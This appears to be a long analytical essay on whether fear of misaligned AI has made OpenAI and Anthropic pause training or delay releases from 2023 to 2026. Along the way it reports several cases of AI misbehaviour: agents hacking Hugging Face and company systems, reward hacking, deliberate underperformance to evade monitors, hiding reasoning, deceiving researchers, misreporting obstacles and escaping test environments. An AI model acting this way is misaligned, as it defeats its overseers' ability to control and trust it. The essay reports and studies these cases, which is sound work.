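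OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. During those months testers looked for harmful answers and ways to misuse the model, and an outside group checked whether it could copy itself and gather resources. Testing of this kind also improves a product, so it's hard to say how much sooner a less worried company would have released GPT-4. According to OpenAI's safety report, forecasters expected that a further six-month delay would reduce the risk of speeding up the race, but OpenAI did not wait.

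### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic launched a safer version for general use. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

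Anthropic gave up two months of sales of Mythos to ordinary customers, although calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. The restriction shows fear of what hackers could do with Mythos rather than fear of the model itself, and it limited customers' access but not training.

Two less famous episodes are better evidence about misalignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company undid three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without properly doing the task. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

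In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. These environments are the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. Its staff were building them faster than they could check them. In some runs they had also accidentally trained a model on its own written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs.

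In both episodes Anthropic responded to misaligned behaviour by interfering with training, not just a release. But a model that cheats is also a worse product, so a company with no fear of losing control might have done the same. Anthropic made a larger sacrifice for security that spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It did this mainly because Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers and the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its controls.

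### OpenAI's first pause

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into four other services. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research computers, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. Until 6 August, most of the computing power that Astra-class models used went to runs to test the new safeguards.

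The next restriction reduced total computing use much less. After warning on 7 August about Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI required all work on the model to move to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A limit on one dangerous model can therefore hold that model back without slowing the company much, because researchers can use the chips for other work.

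The hold on OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run lasted longer. On 18 August OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". On 1 September it disclosed that it had restarted the run on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

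Monitoring may cost OpenAI more than the pause. Its new system checks models' reasoning and actions during training and alerts staff to suspicious activity. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing on top of the work being monitored. The company will have to pay for that extra computing for as long as it keeps the system.

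OpenAI also said that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' estimate that investigating the break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, a small sum for a company reportedly preparing a trillion-dollar share offering.

### Did Astra come out late?

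OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability on 7 August and released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, described the delay only as "an unspecified amount of time". If OpenAI had planned to launch on or after 7 August, the release was delayed by at most 27 days.

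Some of that delay might have happened anyway. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for review before release, and it first released the model only to certain business customers, partly so that it could add computing capacity for "a very large model". The invented Tallis case also involved missing servers, but OpenAI's shortage better explains why the launch was limited than when it happened.

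Fear of misaligned AI was also only part of the reason for the delay. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI worried both that criminals would use Astra to attack computers and that Astra might attack them without being asked. The company trained the model to respect restrictions more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

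But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI released the model, saying it took this trend seriously and was still investigating it.

These events fit Wei Dai's argument about legible safety problems better than the objection that companies never halt work over such problems. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a break-in that everyone could see, and resumed once it had safeguards it considered adequate. A subtler problem, which might make future models much harder to control, did not stop the release of Astra.

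### Anthropic's pause

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in another test. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

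Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment failures. The models seemed to have kept believing that their surroundings were simulated, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic suspected that opportunities to cheat in training had contributed. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to escape its test environment and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than any released model in the comparison. The result gives Anthropic a good reason to pause faulty environments, and it ties the pause to misalignment more closely than a general concern for safety would.

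Anthropic's pause covered only some of the higher-risk environments, and none of its releases appears to have slipped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on 14 August Anthropic said its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. It had probably already paused those environments by then. The statement and the pause are compatible, because training could continue on other tasks.

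### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. Reports differ on the reason. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the pause to several summer incidents in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed it to a research model that had gained limited internet access in September. The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed the government incidents. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the company was responding to AI that had done something without permission.

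The pause did not stop OpenAI from selling models it had already trained. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at about the same time, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). If a training halt of about six days had any visible effect, it would be a later release date for some future model, which outsiders could hardly distinguish from an ordinary engineering delay.

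In the clearest case of misalignment delaying a release, OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and another of how it reported its actions. Gangwar adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar".

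Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while Gangwar called it a cancellation. "Cancellation" seems more accurate, because the next Astra model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2, in November.

This case does well on the first two of the four tests. OpenAI named misaligned behaviour at the time, and it gave up launching a model that Gangwar describes as an expected major improvement, especially at working without human help. The timing also fits, because the decision followed OpenAI's own testing. However, customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so a company could reject GPT-6.1 as a defective product without fearing that it would escape human control.

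It is harder to tell whether the caution lasted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. That resembles one of the two faults in GPT-6.1, although OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduce this. OpenAI may have judged the fault less serious this time, or it may have been less willing to miss another launch.

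OpenAI has also held models back from its own staff. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it suspended one internal model and later restored limited access under tighter controls, which it described as intentionally conservative at first. Such restrictions directly affect research because OpenAI's researchers now use AI agents every day.

### Other reasons to stop

Security repairs explain much of the July pause. Any company that finds intruders in its computers is likely to take some machines offline, whether or not it worries about AI. In a presentation in early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI also spent the September pause on security, setting teams of agents to attack its defences and fixing the flaws they found.

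But OpenAI's own models carried out the July break-in, so repairing the defences was itself a response to misalignment. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI feared a future loss of control or just another embarrassing break-in. It demanded more evidence of alignment before restarting the largest run, which suggests that it wanted more than better security. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it wrote in its own posts that it paused training after that incident.

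Public pressure probably did more to prolong the caution than to start it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the July letter from AI company employees. But OpenAI had shut down its training service eight days before the letter came out. The letter could still have encouraged OpenAI to extend the hold on its largest run, and Anthropic's pause began after the letter.

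Members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But Trump had just told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had no obvious need to cancel a model to please him.

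OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may pay more for a company that seems in control of its products, but less for one that falls behind. Nolan describes the two as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Short, well-publicised pauses would serve that aim. A planned share sale is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI would give up a major launch, unless it expected GPT-6.1 to cause another scandal.

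OpenAI's staff gave it another reason for caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, employees' fear of misalignment may have restrained the company, even if its leaders mainly wanted to keep their staff.

California's lawsuit came too late to have caused any of these decisions. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, more than six weeks after the second pause ended, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reported the case in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). But OpenAI's lawyers could have expected a lawsuit as soon as the break-in became public, so fear of liability remains a plausible motive for the pauses. The suit may also make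 OpenAI more careful from now on, which would make it harder to tell whether the company is being careful because it fears its models or because it fears being sued.

### Would the caution survive a determined rival?

OpenAI showed some willingness to wait when a competitor appeared not to be waiting. It announced its August pause four days after Anthropic said it didn't need one, and kept its largest run on hold for another ten days. But Anthropic was quietly pausing some of its own training around the same time, and neither company stopped long enough to give the other much of a lead. OpenAI was also under pressure to release Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative.

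Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that pacing means laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. By that measure, a two-week pause can be as good as a six-month one if the standard is high enough and the company meets it. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly set their own standards and decided for themselves when they had met them.

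Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary changes "a good first step". He told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. That concern has some support. In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when Reuters reported the findings in October.

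## Calls for a coordinated slowdown and the pace since

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without a promise from rivals to do the same. By then, many people in the industry were calling for a slowdown that every leading developer would join. If such calls restrain anyone, AI development should be slower after them than before. There have been two rounds of calls, in 2023 and 2026, and some of the companies' leaders joined the second.

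### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

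None of those three companies announced a pause. Google merged its two AI laboratories in April and said in May that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and a week later Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download.

Most of this was compatible with the letter, because Claude 2 and Llama 2 were no more powerful than GPT-4. Gemini is the most likely exception. OpenAI even complied in a sense. Altman told a Senate committee in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. But he had already criticised the letter for missing most of the technical detail, so OpenAI was probably keeping to its own schedule.

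OpenAI's most important work in mid-2023 was of a kind the letter hardly anticipated. A project called RLSlow convinced Pachocki that the company could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. He recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, taking in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves and "wondering how to alert people". OpenAI released its first such model the following year.

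In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No company is known to have changed its training schedule afterward. That supports the claim that fear of misaligned AI has no effect, although none of the three had agreed that a pause was the right response.

### What the 2026 calls asked for

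In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide but declined to stop on its own. Quartz reported that, in Anthropic's view, a credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total above 1,200 the next day. The signatories warned that AI might soon advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop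 tools that could later be used to slow AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

This modest request made the letter easy to sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises it for letting people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought it was "softpedaling". By one count on the first evening, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They included Amodei and Pachocki. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

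Pachocki went further in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, calling for the companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

Six days later Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
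2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow development. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman replied the same day that he agreed that pacing was needed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

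### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI both published further proposals on 30 November. Amodei now wanted legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and create the power to block dangerous models. The most novel element was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. To prevent unchecked recursive self-improvement, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models during that period.

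Anthropic also took some steps alone, listed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety and security teams could use it at once. To improve alignment and protect its next model from theft, it postponed pretraining that model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and it paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better defences against misuse. Amodei called these steps experiments and said that no incident had caused the pretraining delay.

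These are better evidence of restraint than the September essay, because six weeks matters in a race where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the motives are mixed, and investors did not seem to mind. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, having fallen below their offer price a week earlier.

The delay to dangerous AI may also be much shorter than the delay to the model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project:

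| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects this figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are medians of very wide ranges. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate the agreement.

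In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

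The suggested yardstick for the limits is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. When Pachocki first proposed the idea on 22 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's models had improved on the company's scale from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki wanted the limits to hold until developers understood their models' behaviour and could monitor it better.

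Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own figures, which laboratories rarely do. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the score reflects only pretraining, not what models later learn through reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. He also argues that companies could game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This could undermine the limit's safety purpose, because reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking.

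Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the loophole in a cap on perplexity using models anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of abilities rose about half as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

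### Why not in 2023?

Amodei says a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

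Amodei cites two developments that preceded his change of mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. His reason and the timing fit well with the claim that fear of misaligned AI leads to restraint.

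The argument about 2023 is more convincing for research than for institutions. The pause letter's signatories had said they would use the time to write shared safety rules and have outsiders audit them. Amodei asked for something very similar three and a half years later, and drafting an audit rule doesn't require a deceptive model. Six months might not have been enough, but the industry would have started earlier.

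On 30 November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people can build it safely. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's request in June for a way to pause together, unless he thinks such a pause is worth preparing for but wrong to start now.

### Releases before and after 12 September

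The companies kept releasing frontier models after Amodei's first essay. These are some of the main releases of 2026:

| Date | Model | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 months after Opus 4.5 |
| 7 April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | About 2 months after Opus 4.6 |
| 9 June | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 9 weeks after Mythos Preview |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 12 weeks after Fable 5 |
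| September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | About 3 months after Fable 5 |
| Late September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | About 3 weeks after GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users) | 3 weeks before Gemini 4 Neon |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Google's fourth model in 7 weeks |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | About 11 weeks, at most, after GPT-6 Astra |
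| November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | About 2 months after Opus 5.5 |

Anthropic's pace hardly changed, and Google sped up, although Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had publicly backed Amodei's call. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported four Google releases in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The number of releases can be misleading, since a company may train several versions together and release them one at a time. But Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Argon, on Artificial Analysis's index, so at least one of the four was a real advance.

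These dates are weak evidence of whether anyone slowed down after 12 September. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for seven months after training it. The gap between training and release is probably shorter now, but the companies must have at least begun training many of the autumn's models before Amodei published anything. A decision in September to train more slowly would show up in releases during 2027. The dates do show that the companies held back few finished models other than GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September.

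### How fast the models improved

What the models can do is a better measure of progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply them tenfold in a year.

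According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, AI models' time horizons grew slightly less than fourfold a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, they would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By November of that year, public models had reached as much as 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

METR's estimate shows that AI improved faster during the year of the calls than in the years before. It cannot show whether the calls had any effect, because it appeared only ten weeks after Amodei's essay. In ten weeks, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 55%. If progress had slowed back to a doubling every seven months in mid-September, the horizon would have grown by about 25%. METR's measurements are far too rough to distinguish 55% growth from 25%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible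 range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Even precise measurements would not show how fast AI would have advanced without the calls for a slowdown, especially now that AI's help with research has raised the speed a company could reach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the central estimate, Anthropic could halve its speed and still match its earlier pace. It could therefore be giving up a great deal of progress without looking any slower from outside.

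Internal plans and records of computing use could settle this, and evaluators inside the companies might see them. So far the public has learned only part of what such evaluators saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason for a company that wants the field to slow down, but a company protecting trade secrets would give the same one.

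### What the companies lobbied for

Companies that say they cannot slow down alone have a particular duty to support laws that would slow everyone, so their lobbying is a useful test of whether they act on what their essays say. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

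Amodei's essay of 30 November was stricter on all three points. He proposed testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Under his proposal, the government could use an administrative process to block models that present an unacceptable risk to the public. He also thought that a federal bill should mainly set a floor and that states should be "free to go further in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

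The leaked draft may have been an opening offer to a reluctant Congress, and Anthropic may have stated what it really wants in the essay. Or the backlash may have pushed Anthropic into a position it would not have taken in private. Either way, the private text was weaker than the public one. The bill Anthropic supports when Congress next votes will be better evidence of what it wants than either text.

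OpenAI's reported lobbying conflicts more directly with its words. Alex Bores accused the company of fighting state audit proposals, including one in Massachusetts, Axios reported. He made the accusation in the same week that Pachocki called for mandatory standards enforced by outside auditors. Bores is a critic of the industry, and a company can reasonably prefer one national rule to many state ones. But no national audit requirement existed at the time, so defeating a state's proposal meant having no requirement at all.

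### Whether competition law excuses them

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to produce less, or to delay a better product, is a standard example, and a joint slowdown could look very like one. GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* had named this obstacle in 2023. It sets out four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

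- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- The developers agree in advance to pause together.
- They all use one auditor and agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires them to test their models and to pause.

The legal risk is greatest when developers make an agreement with one another. It largely disappears if each acts alone or if they are all following a legal requirement.

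In a September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

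The obstacle affects the most valuable kind of restraint. In the worked example, fear makes rivals slow down only if each expects the other to do the same, and a binding agreement is the most obvious way to create that expectation. The lawsuit shows that even agreeing in public carries some legal risk, whether or not the subscribers win.

Antitrust law excuses only some of what the companies have left undone. A company may legally delay its own training, publish its reasons and admit evaluators, as Anthropic has done in part. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, since antitrust law generally protects appeals to the government, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. Fear of antitrust suits can explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have no agreement to slow down, but not a weak bill or a campaign against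 state audits.

The lawsuit might also produce evidence that the essays and release dates cannot provide. The subscribers would need to establish that a slowdown happened in order to show that it harmed them. If the case gets far enough, they will presumably demand the companies' internal schedules from before and after 12 September.

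## Warnings and resignations inside AI companies

Some employees of AI companies already know the internal schedules that the lawsuit might reveal, and a few have tried to change them. Since 2019, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have warned managers, directors and the public that their companies were taking too little care. If fear of misaligned AI restrains companies through their employees, some of those warnings should have delayed a release or a training run, but only one of the best-known cases clearly did.

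| When | The warning | Who received it | What management did | Did a date move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI should be bound to help a safer rival | OpenAI's leaders | Accepted a Microsoft veto | No sign of it |
| November 2023 | Altman had misled people, partly about safety | OpenAI's board | The board fired him, but he soon returned | No sign of it |
| May 2024 | Products were crowding out safety | OpenAI's leaders, then the public | Dissolved the team that complained | No sign of it |
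| July 2024 | OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests | The press, after the launch | Denied cutting corners | No |
| Months before July 2026 | OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly in tests | Top executives | Put the release schedule first | No |
| 27 June 2026 | Agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff | Let the test continue | No |
| September 2026 | AI companies were "gambling with our lives" | The public | Gave no immediate reply | No sign of it |
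| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions | OpenAI's safety leaders | Cancelled the launch | Yes |
| October 2026 | OpenAI should protect monitoring and outside scrutiny | OpenAI's safety committees | Agreed, but defended firing the authors | No sign of it |

The public record probably understates the influence of staff, because they have little reason to leak warnings that management heeded. When Anthropic undid three days of training in February 2026 because its model was cheating, an employee presumably raised the problem. Outsiders know about the reversal only because Anthropic chose to publish an account.

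### From the Microsoft deal to the board crisis

OpenAI's charter included a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that came close to building AGI safely before OpenAI did. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made this promise his top safety demand. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft could veto a merger with any such project, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker.

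Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic. Several of them had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model. Losing them may have slowed OpenAI for a while, but nobody has shown that it did. Amodei objected to Sam Altman as well as to OpenAI's approach to safety, writing in his private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

Safety was one subject of OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023, but the main cause was distrust of the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of Ilya Sutskever's memos about Altman opened with a list of alleged habits, the first of which was "Lying". The directors who fired Altman believed he had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols, among other things. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Being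 unable to trust what they heard about safety would have given the directors good reason to act, but there is no sign that they were trying to stop a particular model.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned within days. Fortune (2024) called it a dramatic display of the power of an organisation "marching in lockstep". It is the clearest case of employees forcing a frontier company to change course, and their aim was to reinstate the chief executive. An outside investigation of the allegations against him ended without a written report.

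### The team that was promised a fifth of the computing

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. The company pledged the team a fifth of its computing power. The New Yorker found that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If so, OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of what it had promised. This is stronger evidence for the no-effect claim than any resignation, because it shows how much computing power the company was willing to devote to a danger it had said could lead to human extinction.

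Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, but the company dissolved their team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, said in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AI's long-term risks had left by August. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September.

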